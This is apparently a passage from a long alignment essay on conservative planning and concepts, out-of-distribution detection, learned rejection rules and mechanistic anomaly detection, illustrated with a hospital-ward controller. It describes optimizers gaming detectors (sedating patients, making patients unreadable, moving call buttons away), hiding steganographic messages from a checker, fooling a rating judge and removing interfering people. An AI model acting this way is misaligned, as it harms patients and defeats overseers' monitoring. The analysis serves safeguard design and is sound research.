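Conservative planning extends the idea of conservative concepts from outcomes to the steps toward them. A conservative planner would make a burrito by buying ingredients at a shop and cooking them, not by building nanomachines to assemble it. In another Arbital example, an AI watches human players run around in a computer game and then has to move a box across a room. The AI can fly, but a conservative plan keeps it on the ground because the players it watched moved that way.

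Restricting an AI to plans that resemble approved ones gives some protection when another safeguard fails. Suppose an AI is told to paint cars pink, and a flaw in its measure of side effects leads it to favor turning all matter within reach into pink cars. The restriction would rule out this plan because it includes steps, such as dismantling stars, that are unlike anything in an approved plan. Similarly, a ward controller that suddenly gained access to a drug-synthesis laboratory would keep using the hospital pharmacy.

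But ordinary means can lead to bad results. One early proposal was to train an AI to produce smiling faces, and the standard worry is that it would fill all available space with microscopic ones. Arbital's conservative version might require smiles attached to human heads that experience pleasure, and it might produce them only with existing drugs such as heroin. The entry describes this outcome as closer to the intended goal than microscopic faces, but not as a solution. On the ward, a sedative at a permitted dose is a very ordinary means.

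Sometimes the best available step is an unusual one. A controller might propose moving a dying patient's bed into the garden, which no tested night included. It can flag the step and ask a nurse instead of rejecting the plan. Arbital distinguishes between making a plan with few unusual steps and making any plan and then reporting its unusual steps. Flagging makes a narrow boundary less restrictive, since a wrongly excluded option only has to wait for an answer. However, the nurse's approval doesn't show that the detector is accurate in the garden, so for that night her judgement has to replace the detector's report, and someone has to keep the controller from optimizing the detector's reading there.

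A step can also deserve a flag for reasons other than rarity. *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* describes a human assistant who, when surprised by a situation or torn about what to do, should either do only what seems clearly good in every respect or stop and ask. A permitted dose of sedative isn't unusual, but an assistant might well be torn about giving it to a patient who only wants company.

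### The features that nobody measures

A membership test can check only some features of the ward. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) considered a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which is bad if people care about one of them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. People care about L attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but the robot's objective includes only J of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. If the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an included one. That would raise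 its score, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a website that ranks content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best the designer can do is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the robot maximizes the sum of revenue and engagement quality, it ends up with 7.07 of each and, if the minimum is zero, none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their simulations, the designer's utility rises at first and eventually falls below where it started, whichever two attributes the robot optimizes.

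The extremes come from skilled search, not just from a bad objective. Marklund and colleagues compare two humanoid robots. One uses an untrained neural network to choose its movements, so it falls over and lies there. The other is superintelligent and uses an untrained network to score what its camera sees, so it rearranges the world to look like whatever scores highest.

Now suppose the ward has 40 hours of nursing time per night, and the membership test checks the temperature, the light, all drug doses and the total nursing time. Nurses normally spend ten of those hours turning patients who can't move, which prevents pressure sores. Sleeping patients don't ask to be turned, and the detector's reading doesn't fall when the turning stops, but the reading rises with every extra hour spent answering calls. The controller will therefore move all ten hours to calls. Every checked feature still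 has its usual value, so the test classifies the night as ordinary, even though nurses turned patients on every tested night.

Once a designer notices this, she can require between 8 and 12 hours of turning. The controller will then settle on 8 and gain the rest from another unchecked feature. Yudkowsky's *Edge instantiation* illustrates this pattern with the sorcerer's apprentice, who has to fill a cauldron and floods the workshop. If a rule forbids him to move more than 50 kilograms, he builds helpers that weigh less than that, and they flood the workshop.

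The eight-hour minimum still has some use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that pushing unmentioned attributes to their minimum may not be harmful, and their guarantee of arbitrarily large losses requires that some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. A domain that keeps a feature within its tested range limits how far that feature can fall. This works only for features that someone measures, which is a good reason to measure many, including some that the detector ignores.

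Holding a variable at an ordinary value can itself push something else to an extreme. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers a factory AI that has to keep production v at 15 and loses (v − 15)² points for missing the target. Its expected score is

E[−(v − 15)²] = −Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)²

The AI can bring the second term to zero by doing its job. But it can still gain by reducing the variance, perhaps by building spare capacity, taking over its suppliers or removing people who could interfere. Similarly, a ward controller that must hold the temperature at exactly 21 degrees may keep the doors shut and visitors out. If an AI's objective is to maximize the probability of staying inside the domain, that probability is another quantity it can push to an extreme.

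### Loopholes in the boundary

Arbital itself states the main objection to relying on conservatism. Applied to the ward, it has four premises:

1. The boundary must admit some states that nobody has tested, or the controller can't do anything.
2. Some of these untested states may be ones that the detector badly overrates.
3. A strong optimizer will find the admitted state with the highest score.
4. Overrated states are more likely than others to have the highest score.

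So the boundary has to be free of loopholes, which is the same demand that people had hoped to stop making of the detector.

The screwdriver example establishes the first premise, and the fourth describes the effect of search on noisy scores. The third is a matter of degree, since a weak optimizer may miss a rare state. Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. According to Arbital, the central notion of conservatism might be simple enough to have no loopholes. But it might also admit a few dangerous instances, and a strong optimizer would need only a few.

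To cause harm, however, a state has to deceive two components at once. In the ward with a million reachable states, ten states outside the validated domain scored 1.0 but were worth nothing. Suppose that the learned boundary wrongly admits 1% of the outside states, and that its mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's. The probability that at least one of the ten gets in is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10

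This is a large improvement, since the controller could reach all ten without a boundary. With 1,000 such states instead of ten, at least one would almost certainly fall inside the boundary. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because the boundary and the detector may use the same cameras and learn from the same test nights.

One of Arbital's two proposals for making the boundary safer is to refer unusual steps, and unusual ways of achieving the goal, to a person before the AI acts. The entry notes that this has the usual problems with user checking. Taylor and colleagues give an extreme example, in which one program draws pictures of cats and hides an encrypted message in bits that would look random anyway. A second program that checks the pictures can't tell which ones contain a message without the recipient's private key, even if it is more intelligent than the first. A tired nurse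 checking a treatment schedule is in a weaker position than the second program. Flagging also doesn't catch loopholes, which are bad states that the boundary marks as ordinary, because the controller refers a state to the nurse only if the boundary marks it as unusual.

The other remedy treats a state as suspicious if it is the only one inside the boundary with the special property the optimizer is looking for. If one admitted state has a reading of 0.99 and all the others are below 0.86, the rule would exclude that state even though it passes every other test. This would catch an isolated error, but not a hundred nearly identical wards full of sedated patients, since none of them is unique. The rule may also exclude too much. Some state always has the highest reading, and if that counts as a special property, then excluding that state gives the next-highest one the same property. A related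 difficulty, raised on Arbital, is that anything the AI plans is special because the AI planned it. Unless a designer can say which special properties count, the rule excludes either very little or everything.

### Whether "definitely a burrito" needs special machinery

Christiano (2016) doubted that designers need a separate mechanism for conservative concepts. He suggested that the AI keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and make the thing most likely to be a burrito, which need not be the most burrito-like thing. If some plausible meanings exclude a strange object, that object is less likely to be a burrito, so the AI avoids it.

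Yudkowsky wasn't sure that this amounts to the same thing. If fresh burritos are the positive examples and stale ones the negative, the AI might make a burrito far fresher than any found in a kitchen. It might consider the hypothesis that a burrito can be too fresh, but he didn't think one could count on that. Or the AI might learn a model of how people recognise burritos, then make a weird object whose appearance makes them feel certain it is a burrito. He said the two approaches might coincide given enough hypotheses, but thought that building in conservatism directly might be easier for systems not far above human ability.

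Three days later Christiano distinguished two situations. In the first, people hope the AI will extend the concept to new cases as they intended, which he felt hopeless about. In the second, they have an actual process that would recognise a burrito given enough time, and "burrito" means whatever that process would accept, so the AI only has to avoid mistakes. If "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn, an AI that learns it can get a high reward by making only things that fit it, so nobody has to build the concept in.

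Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a rating machine that the AI couldn't seize or fool, for instance with a poison unknown to the people who built it. Christiano answered that much depends on how strong the judge has to be, and he was fairly hopeful if it needs to be only modestly stronger than the AI. Someone who judges 1% of the burritos can use 50 times as much computation on each as the AI used to make it, and this increases total computation by only half. He didn't claim that simply asking such a judge would be enough. He said the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win.

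His argument has some force for familiar patients. Nurses can spend an hour talking to a patient the next morning, and a learner could use their judgments to work out which nights are definitely good. Judging 1% of nights may be enough to teach the learner, but it would probably miss a single disastrous one. For an unfamiliar kind of mind, nobody has a process that gives the right answer even with unlimited time, so the learner has to extend the concept to new cases, which Christiano felt hopeless about. Yudkowsky expected generalizing cautiously from examples to be much easier than writing down an ideal criterion, but a collection of human patients contains no examples of unfamiliar minds.

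### Which error is the cautious one

A burrito-maker with a narrow concept of "burrito" harms nobody by rejecting some good burritos, but a narrow concept of "person" could harm the people it excludes. In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), Yudkowsky worried about an AI that predicts people by modelling them in detail. A sufficiently accurate model of a person may itself be a person, and the AI might create and delete trillions of them as it discards hypotheses. A ward controller that predicts how each patient will respond to each drug could raise the same problem on a smaller scale.

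He proposed a filter that always returns 1 for a person and may return either 0 or 1 for anything else. A 0 therefore means "definitely not a person" and a 1 means "don't know". The AI may run only the models for which the filter returns 0. The filter may fail to recognize any number of non-persons, but it must never classify a person as a non-person. Its concept of "non-person" is therefore narrow, which makes its concept of "possible person" very broad.

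Designers can combine several such filters, and a 0 from any of them is enough to clear a computation. This lets each filter specialise, perhaps one in weather models and another in simple circuits. But a single wrong 0 from any filter would clear a person for deletion. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no nontrivial filter to offer. His trivial example, in *Nonperson predicate*, is a test that clears only rocks. It never makes a dangerous mistake, but it clears none of the computations the AI needs for thinking.

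Yudkowsky's *Mindcrime* explains why it is hard to do better. People disagree profoundly about which programs are conscious. A filter also cannot clear a whole class of programs if that class can perform arbitrary computations, because even a model of gravity might contain a person if the bodies it describes form a computer. (Armstrong's agent hidden in the movements of the solar system is the same difficulty in reverse.) And if the filter blocks the obvious ways to model people, an AI under pressure to predict them well may find an odd method that passes the filter but still creates a person.

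On the ward, the designer has two tests that are cautious in different directions. The test for satisfied wants may return "satisfied" only when that is certain, because the controller will treat the answer as success. If the test misses some contented patients, the controller does some unnecessary work. The test for non-persons may return "definitely not a person" only when that is certain, because the controller may then delete or discard anything given that label.

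Suppose the designer trains one conservative concept of "agent" on scans of adult patients and nurses, and the controller uses it both to add up satisfied wants and to decide what it may throw away. The concept is cautious for the first purpose, because cheap gadgets with trivial goals don't count as agents and so can't raise the score. It is reckless for the second, because anything unlike an adult human is classified as "not an agent", including a simulated patient and perhaps a premature baby in an incubator. A broad concept would protect the baby but also let the gadgets raise the score.

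Whether a concept is conservative therefore depends on how the controller uses the classification. The concept used to permit an action, whether deleting something or claiming success, has to be narrow.

### An unfamiliar mind on the ward

Suppose a hospital computer runs a detailed simulation of one patient's brain to predict how he will react to drugs. Nobody knows whether the simulation is a moral patient. The controller could delete it to free computing power, or copy it and try to satisfy the copies' wants.

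| Detector's report | What the controller may do | If the simulation is a moral patient | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not a moral patient" | Delete it | The controller kills someone | No harm |
| "Moral patient, wants satisfied" | Keep it, copy it and count it in the score | Its real wants may go unmet despite a good reading | Copies inflate the score |
| "Don't know" | Keep it, but leave it out of the score | It survives, but nobody serves its wants | It takes up computing power |

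A detector that can return only "moral patient" or "not a moral patient" has to risk one of the two serious errors. Suppose it assigns a 5% probability that the simulation is a moral patient. With a cut-off at 50%, it reports "not a moral patient", and the controller may delete the simulation. A cut-off at 1% protects the simulation but also includes its reading in the ward's average. If the ward has 20 human patients with an average reading of 0.60, and the controller adds 180 copies of the simulation with a reading of 1.0 each, the average rises to 0.96, although none of the 20 people is better off.

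The designer can avoid both errors by using two cut-offs. The controller may delete something only if the probability that it is a moral patient is below, for example, one in 10,000, and may count it only if the probability is above 99%. Anything in between is labelled "don't know". Taylor and colleagues similarly suggest defining a conservative concept as the set of unambiguously positive instances. The ambiguous cases then need a separate category, since they aren't unambiguously negative either. Whether a learned detector can abstain when it should is a separate problem, and the third label doesn't help if the detector is confidently wrong about the simulation.

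The third answer also gives the optimizer something new to exploit. Suppose that 16 of the 20 patients have a reading of 0.70 and four have a reading of 0.20, which again averages 0.60. If patients with a "don't know" drop out of the average, the controller can raise it to 0.70 by making the four unhappy patients impossible to read, perhaps with an unusual drug. If they count as zero instead, doing this lowers the average to 0.56, so the controller has no reason to do it. But if the simulation also counts as zero, its presence lowers the average to 0.57, and the controller gains by preventing such minds from arriving. A better rule keeps anyone the detector could read at the start in the average, and counts them as zero if the detector can no longer read them. It leaves out any being the detector could never read, and protects that being from deletion, until someone has tested the detector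 on minds of that kind.

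## Recognising that a state lies outside the tested domain

A membership test has to work against a controller that searches for states that pass it and also get a high detector reading, whereas most alarms only have to catch accidental faults. The designer therefore needs to know whether a test's guarantee still holds when the controller selects states because they pass.

### Disagreement among hypotheses

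A learner can treat a case as unfamiliar when hypotheses that fit all its past data make different predictions about it. Taylor and colleagues illustrate this with a parable about an army's neural network that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The Soviet tanks had all been photographed on sunny days and the American tanks on cloudy ones, so the network had only learned to measure brightness. A learner that kept both "tank type" and "brightness" as hypotheses would have requested help with a picture of an American tank in the sun.

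"Knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008, turns this into a guarantee. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2016 talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes it as a game:

1. Someone picks a true rule from a known set of hypotheses. For each case, the rule gives the probability that a person would label it "yes".
2. A case arrives, and the learner either states a probability or outputs "don't know".
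3. If the stated probability is off by more than ε, the learner loses.
4. If the output is "don't know", a person labels the case and the learner drops any hypothesis that the labels have made implausible.

The learner must avoid losing and must not output "don't know" too often. It outputs a probability only when the remaining hypotheses assign probabilities within ε of each other.

Suppose the learner has to decide which things on the ward are occupants that want something. It has three hypotheses, and for simplicity each gives a definite yes or no. A visitor then brings in a robot pet that has learned to whimper near people who pick it up.

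| Case | "Has a living body" | "Changes what it does when that pays off" | "Moves and makes sounds by itself" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient who is awake | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drip stand | No | No | No |
| Robot pet | No | Yes | Yes |
| Simulated patient on the hospital's server | No | Yes | No |

The learner classifies the patient and the drip stand without help, but outputs "don't know" for the robot pet. If a person labels the pet "no", only the living-body hypothesis remains. If the label is "yes", the other two remain, and the learner will output "don't know" again for the simulated patient. Each label given after a "don't know" eliminates at least one hypothesis, so with N hypotheses and correct labels the learner outputs "don't know" at most N − 1 times, or twice in this case.

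This guarantee doesn't assume that cases come at random from some distribution, so even a hostile controller can choose every case with full knowledge of the learner and never get a wrong classification. But the set of hypotheses must include a correct one. Suppose that the true rule is "can suffer", which isn't one of the three, and that the simulated patient can suffer while the robot pet can't. A person correctly labels the pet "no", which leaves only the living-body hypothesis. The learner then reports that the simulated patient wants nothing, instead of outputting "don't know", because no remaining hypothesis gives a different answer.

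KWIK assumes that one of the learner's hypotheses is true. MIRI considers this one of KWIK's main problems, since the real universe is too big to be one of those hypotheses. Szita and Szepesvári (2011) developed a version that tolerates some missing hypotheses, but Taylor and colleagues report that the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of features, even if every hypothesis is linear.

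MIRI also suggests a weaker assumption. Let P be the distribution over rules that the learner should have started with, and Q the distribution it actually starts with. The assumption is that Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every rule f. Then any event with probability δ under Q has probability at most kδ under P. For example, if k = 1,000 and the learner acts only when the chance of disaster under Q is below one in a million, the chance under P is below one in 1,000. The talk reports encouraging initial results in some cases but describes the work as incomplete.

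A learner may keep asking questions forever even if one of its hypotheses is correct. KWIK algorithms are efficient only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as small finite ones. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, point out that when cases can arrive in any order, a learner can't even learn an interval on a line. Suppose the detector is accurate up to some unknown dose of a drug between 10 and 20 mg. The controller proposes 15 mg, and a tester finds the detector accurate there. The controller then proposes 17.5 mg, then 18.75 mg, and so on. The learner never makes a mistake, but it may have to output "don't know" forever. If the pump works in steps of 0.1 mg, there are only 99 doses in between, so the learner asks at most 99 questions.

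### Distance from the tested states

A simpler test measures how far a state is from those that people have tested. Fath Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari (2025), in *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design*, applied such a test to an optimizer that designs wings. They ran 150,000 simulations of wings in flight and trained five neural networks on part of the data to predict the simulator's results. The optimizer then searched for wings that the networks rated highly.

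Twelve numbers described each wing and its flight conditions, each scaled by how much it varied in the training data. The membership test averaged the distance to the 20 nearest training points and rejected any candidate whose average exceeded 1.38104. This limit was fixed before the search, using 15,000 separate simulations, 95% of which fell within it.

The optimizer evaluated 16,384 wing shapes, and 13,418 of them (81.9%) passed the distance test at all three flight speeds. Of these, 2,998 also met the other constraints. Fath Lipaei and colleagues selected 20 of the best and simulated each one at all three speeds. All 60 new simulations satisfied the constraints on lift, stability and load. The networks also had error margins for 14 quantities, and in 58 of the 60 simulations all 14 values fell within them. In the other two, the networks slightly underestimated drag at the lowest speed.

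The margins came from conformal prediction, which widens a model's error bars until they cover the true value in a chosen share of held-out cases, here 95%. Without this step, margins based on the disagreement among the five networks covered all 14 values in only 10 of the 60 runs. Any test based on disagreement can fail in this way, because networks trained on the same data can agree with each other and still be wrong.

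Distance tended to indicate where the networks were unreliable. On 12,000 deliberately extreme cases, the margins covered all 14 values 73.8% of the time, compared with 94.7% for ordinary cases. But the limit of 1.38104 would have excluded only 7,163 of the extreme cases. Some of the other 4,837 were unusual in their loads or stability rather than their shape.

The conformal guarantee no longer holds when an optimizer chooses the cases, because it assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that the order of the cases makes no difference to their probability. Fath Lipaei and colleagues acknowledge that wings selected by an optimizer violate this assumption, so they describe the 58 successes as an empirical check. The check was fairly mild, since the optimizer compared points spread evenly over the design space and did not move towards designs where the networks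 were wrong. All 60 runs kept within the distance limit, so they don't show how much worse a search without it would have done. The same simulator provided both the training data and the final test, but nobody has a simulator that returns patients' true wants.

If the detector's error can't change quickly between nearby states, limiting the distance from tested states bounds the error however hard the controller searches. If the error is at most e at every tested state and grows by at most L per unit of distance, it is at most e + L·r at every state within distance r of a tested one. With e = 0.01, L = 0.1 and r = 0.1, the bound is 0.02. But a few tests can't establish L, because the error might jump between the tested states.

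### Why distance and density depend on the features

Someone has to decide what to measure and in which units. Suppose the detector was tested on a night at 21 degrees with 2 mg of a sedative, and there are two new nights, one at 24 degrees with the same dose and the other at 21 degrees with 10 mg. In degrees and milligrams, the new nights are at distances of 3 and 8 from the tested one. In degrees and grams, the distances are 3 and 0.008, so the night with five times the dose looks almost identical to the tested one. Dividing each feature by its usual variation, as in the wing study, removes the dependence on units, but it treats one standard deviation of temperature as equal to one of sedative dose, which isn't obviously right either.

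The distance test uses the same shape and flight conditions from which the simulator calculates a wing's behaviour, so the test omits no relevant feature. On the ward, if nobody records when nurses turn immobile patients, a night when the nurses stop turning them can be at distance zero from a tested night.

Density tests have a similar problem. They estimate how much probability the tested states put near each point and reject points where there is little. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) shows that relabelling the states can change which ones have high density, even if someone knows the density exactly. Suppose a lamp's dimmer setting x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and its brightness is y = x². Measured by the setting, all nights have the same density. Measured by brightness, the density is

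p(y) = 1/(2x)

which is 5 at a setting of 0.1 and about 0.56 at a setting of 0.9. The dim night now looks nine times as ordinary as the bright one, although the lamp and the nights are the same. The paper recommends building in prior knowledge about what counts as an anomaly, which on the ward means deciding which differences affect the detector.

High density doesn't imply that a state is typical either. Suppose a night has 100 independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest at the point where every feature is exactly average. On an ordinary night some features are above average and others are below, which puts the night about √100 = 10 from that point. The density at the average point is about e^50 times as high as on an ordinary night, yet the chance of a night within distance 5 of it is less than one in a trillion. *Further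 Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) uses the same example with any number of features. A ward on which all pulses, movements and noise levels are exactly average would easily pass a density test, but it may contain only sedated patients.

This also happens with real data. According to *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, assign higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of picture they were trained on. Yet they never generate pictures that look like house numbers. The paper proposes testing whether a state's density is close to its usual value, rather than whether it is high, which would rule out the perfectly average ward.

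A controller can also get around a typicality test that uses only density. Suppose that on one night 99 features are exactly average and the sedative dose is ten standard deviations above average. That night is at distance 10 from the centre, just as an ordinary night is, so it has the same density and passes the test. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection* adds that nobody had yet applied typicality successfully to single cases from general distributions.

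### Rejection rules with proven error rates

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a guarantee for states that an adversary chooses. Let P be the distribution of ordinary nights and Q the distribution of nights that the controller proposes. The learner gets n labelled nights from P and n unlabelled nights from Q. It returns a classifier h and a set S of states that it is willing to classify, and abstains on the rest. On the ward, the labels could record whether the detector was accurate, so that a state belongs to the domain if it is in S and h classifies the detector as accurate there. The guarantee limits two quantities:

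- the probability that a night from P is outside S;
- the probability that a night from Q is inside S and h misclassifies it.

The guarantee doesn't limit how many of the controller's proposals the learner rejects. If the controller proposes only bizarre nights, the learner may have to reject them all. The rejection rate on Q is at most the rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they don't overlap.

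The algorithm, called Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train h on the labelled nights.
2. Look for another rule c that agrees with h on all labelled nights but disagrees with it on as many as possible of the proposed nights still in S.
3. If they disagree on more than a fraction ε of all proposed nights, remove every state on which they disagree from S and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the proposed nights, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. If h still misclassified more than that fraction of the nights in S at the end, the algorithm could have picked the true rule as c and wouldn't have stopped, because the true rule agrees with h on every labelled night and disagrees wherever h is wrong. The argument requires, as KWIK does, that the true rule is in the learner's set, and also that it is the same for tested and proposed nights.

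The learner needs the unlabelled proposals to identify which gaps in the test data the controller will use. Suppose the detector misreads patients in one narrow range of doses, and no tested night fell in that range. The range could be in any gap between two tested doses. Without the proposals, the learner could be sure of avoiding it only by rejecting every gap, which would also exclude most future ordinary nights. The proposals allow it to reject only the gaps that contain more than, say, five of them. The bad range is inside a single gap, so at most five accepted proposals are misread.

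With probability at least 1 − δ, the rejection rate on P is at most ε* and the error rate on Q at most 2ε*, where

ε* = √(8d · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n

and d is the VC dimension of the set of rules, the largest number of states that the rules can label in every possible way. With d = 10, δ = 0.01 and a million nights of each kind, ε* is about 0.034, so up to 6.8% of proposals could be accepted and misclassified. With 10,000 nights of each kind, the error bound is 57%, which is useless. A better algorithm wouldn't help much, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some sets of rules no learner can do better than a constant times √(d/n).

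A second theorem allows an adversary who knows the training data, the true rule, h and the algorithm, and who can pick all n test cases. With d = 10 and δ = 0.01, the error rate for a million cases is still at most about 2%. But that allows about 20,000 errors, and the learner chooses S only after it has seen all the cases. A controller that can then search S for the best proposal could exploit any one of those errors. The bound would be more useful if a random draw from the whole list decided which proposal to carry out, with an ordinary night as the substitute if the draw landed on a rejected one. The chance of carrying out a misclassified proposal would then be at most about 2%, whatever proposals the controller put on the list.

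Rejectron is better at stopping a controller that keeps exploiting the same detector error. Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten lower-case letters, found letters that it misread and put many copies of them in the test set. A method that picks the accepted set S without looking at the test set can't detect this repetition, but a simple variant of Rejectron rejected most of the repeated letters and kept high accuracy on the rest. On a ward, someone would have to check the controller's proposals in batches before it acts, since otherwise the harm would come before the check.

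### Later work on learned rejection

Rejectron needs a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any given data, and finding that rule can be computationally infeasible even for simple sets of rules. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, therefore let the learner reject an entire batch instead of single cases. If the learner accepts a batch, its error on the batch's distribution must be small, and if the batch comes from the training distribution, the learner must accept it with high probability. One of their algorithms compares the averages, variances, correlations and higher moments of the training cases and the batch, and rejects the batch if any of them differ too much.

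Efficient algorithms exist for several sets of rules, such as small decision trees and rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a cut-off, but they require training data with a convenient distribution, such as a normal one. For monotone rules, which never change from "good" to "bad" when a feature increases, the running time must grow exponentially with the number of features. This is a problem for the ward, where even a rule as simple as "more pain relief and more company never make things worse" is monotone.

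*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that rejecting whole batches is no easier than rejecting single cases if the training data can have any distribution. A learner that rejects a batch has told it apart from the training data, which yields a test for single cases that is slightly better than guessing. The paper's algorithm combines many such tests into a reliable one. Learning even weighted sums in this setting is therefore at least as hard as an old unsolved problem in learning theory.

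The difficulty disappears for weighted sums if the learner can choose which cases are labelled before it receives the test set. On the ward, staff would have to stage particular nights and check the detector on them, instead of only recording what happens. This may be the most practical lesson from the literature on learned rejection, although a ward's rules are unlikely to be a single weighted sum.

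All these guarantees get weaker if no rule in the set is perfect. If the best rule errs on a fraction η of both ordinary and proposed cases, Goldwasser and colleagues show that in general errors and rejections can't both be far below √η, which is 10% for η = 1%. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a bound of the form

error on accepted cases ≤ λ_test + R · (λ_train + training error) + ε

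where the λs are the errors of a reference rule on test and training data, and R is a number greater than 1. If all three errors and ε are 1% and R is 10, the bound is 22%.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends Rejectron from single cases to sequences of actions, so that a system imitating an expert can stop partway through. This sequential setting is closer to a ward controller's, since each action the controller takes changes the state it must assess next.

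### Familiar readings from unfamiliar mechanisms

Mechanistic anomaly detection examines how the detector computes a reading, rather than whether the state looks familiar. On tested nights, a reading of 0.8 might depend on patients' faces and voices. On another night, the detector might produce the same 0.8 because it has stopped counting the most heavily sedated patients. The ward and the reading could both look ordinary even though the computation has changed.

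In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), a defender has a trained network and a trusted set of inputs on which it behaves normally. For each new input, the defender must decide whether the output comes from the same internal mechanisms as on the trusted inputs. The paper measures this with influence functions, which estimate how far the network's behaviour on two inputs depends on the same parameters. The defender flags a new input if this estimate is low for every trusted input it is compared with.

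*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many combinations of internal features and scoring rules for detecting anomalies. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The paper concludes that the technique may be effective when little is at stake, and that high-stakes use probably requires better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

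The ward's mechanisms can also change, rather than the detector. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) uses a causal graph to distinguish a faulty measurement from a real change in how one variable affects another. Suppose the thermometer suddenly shows 30 degrees. If patients throw off their blankets and the cooling system works harder, the ward is probably hot because something has changed in how it is heated. If nothing else reacts, the thermometer is probably wrong. The same comparison could expose a controller that replays an old recording through a single instrument, but not one that replays matching recordings through all of them.

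A detector can be wrong even when it works the same way it did in testing. Suppose it classifies patients as contented when they don't press the call button, and this was accurate on every tested night. If the controller moves the buttons out of reach, the detector will still classify the patients as contented, using the same computation, so inspecting its internals will reveal no anomaly. Mechanistic tests are therefore better at catching errors that come from a new computation than errors that a familiar computation makes in new circumstances.

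None of this work guarantees protection against an optimizer that searches for inputs with low anomaly scores. Goldwasser and colleagues recount a discouraging result from a related field, in which Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten proposed methods for detecting inputs designed to fool a classifier and bypassed all of them. Those methods weren't mechanistic tests of the recent kind, and an attacker who edits images has more freedom than a controller that has to move beds and adjust drips. But a mechanistic test that catches accidental anomalies still needs to be tested against deliberate search before a hospital relies on it.

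### When unfamiliarity can be learned

Recognising inputs that don't come from the training distribution is called out-of-distribution detection. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang and Li (2024) prove that under some conditions no algorithm can learn to do this, and identify practical scenarios in which those conditions don't hold.

One obstacle is that ordinary and strange states can overlap. If their distributions share 10% of their probability, any test's false-alarm rate and its rate of missed strange states add up to at least 10%, because the test can't treat identical states differently. Two nights on the ward, for example, may match in every recorded feature and differ only in something nobody measures. More data of the same kind doesn't help, but another sensor might.

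*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) turns several of the negative results into positive ones by requiring only non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability means, roughly, that one number of examples is enough for every problem of a given type, whereas non-uniform learnability lets the required number depend on the problem. If the strange states come from a fixed source, a tester who keeps collecting examples will eventually have enough. This is less reassuring on the ward, because after testing ends the controller can choose a kind of strange state that the tester would have needed more examples to learn to recognise.

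Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, criticise the most popular detection methods, which rely on a classifier's uncertainty or on distance in its internal features. A classifier can be uncertain about a familiar case and confident about an unfamiliar one. For example, one that sorts patients into "calm" and "distressed" may be uncertain about an ordinary patient who is a bit restless, but classify a motionless robot pet as calm with near certainty. Li and colleagues find that larger models, more data and training on outliers don't remove the problem, and that density-based methods also have fundamental limits.

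Only half of this criticism applies to a membership test. Excluding the restless patient is reasonable even though her state is familiar, because the detector may well give a wrong reading for her. The dangerous error is a confident reading for the robot pet, and a controller that searches for high readings will tend to find cases like it.

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, use out-of-distribution detection only as a first layer. A second layer shows a human operator what is going on inside the system, so that the operator can judge whether it has failed or adapted to something new. They assume that ordinary cybersecurity keeps adversarial inputs out. But keeping intruders off a hospital's network wouldn't stop the hospital's own controller from steering the ward into states that the monitor misjudges.

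## Keeping the optimizer close to a familiar distribution

A boundary permits every state inside it equally, so the controller may pick the strangest night that passes the membership test and repeat it forever. A soft limit instead caps how much more likely any outcome can be under the controller than under ordinary behaviour. The designer starts from a familiar distribution, which gives the probability of each ordinary choice, such as each night schedule that the ward's nurses might draw up. If the nurses choose some odd schedule once in a million nights, a cap of 100 lets the controller choose it at most once in 10,000 nights, however high the detector's score. Nobody has to work out which schedules the detector scores wrongly, as long as the nurses rarely choose them.

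### Quantilizers

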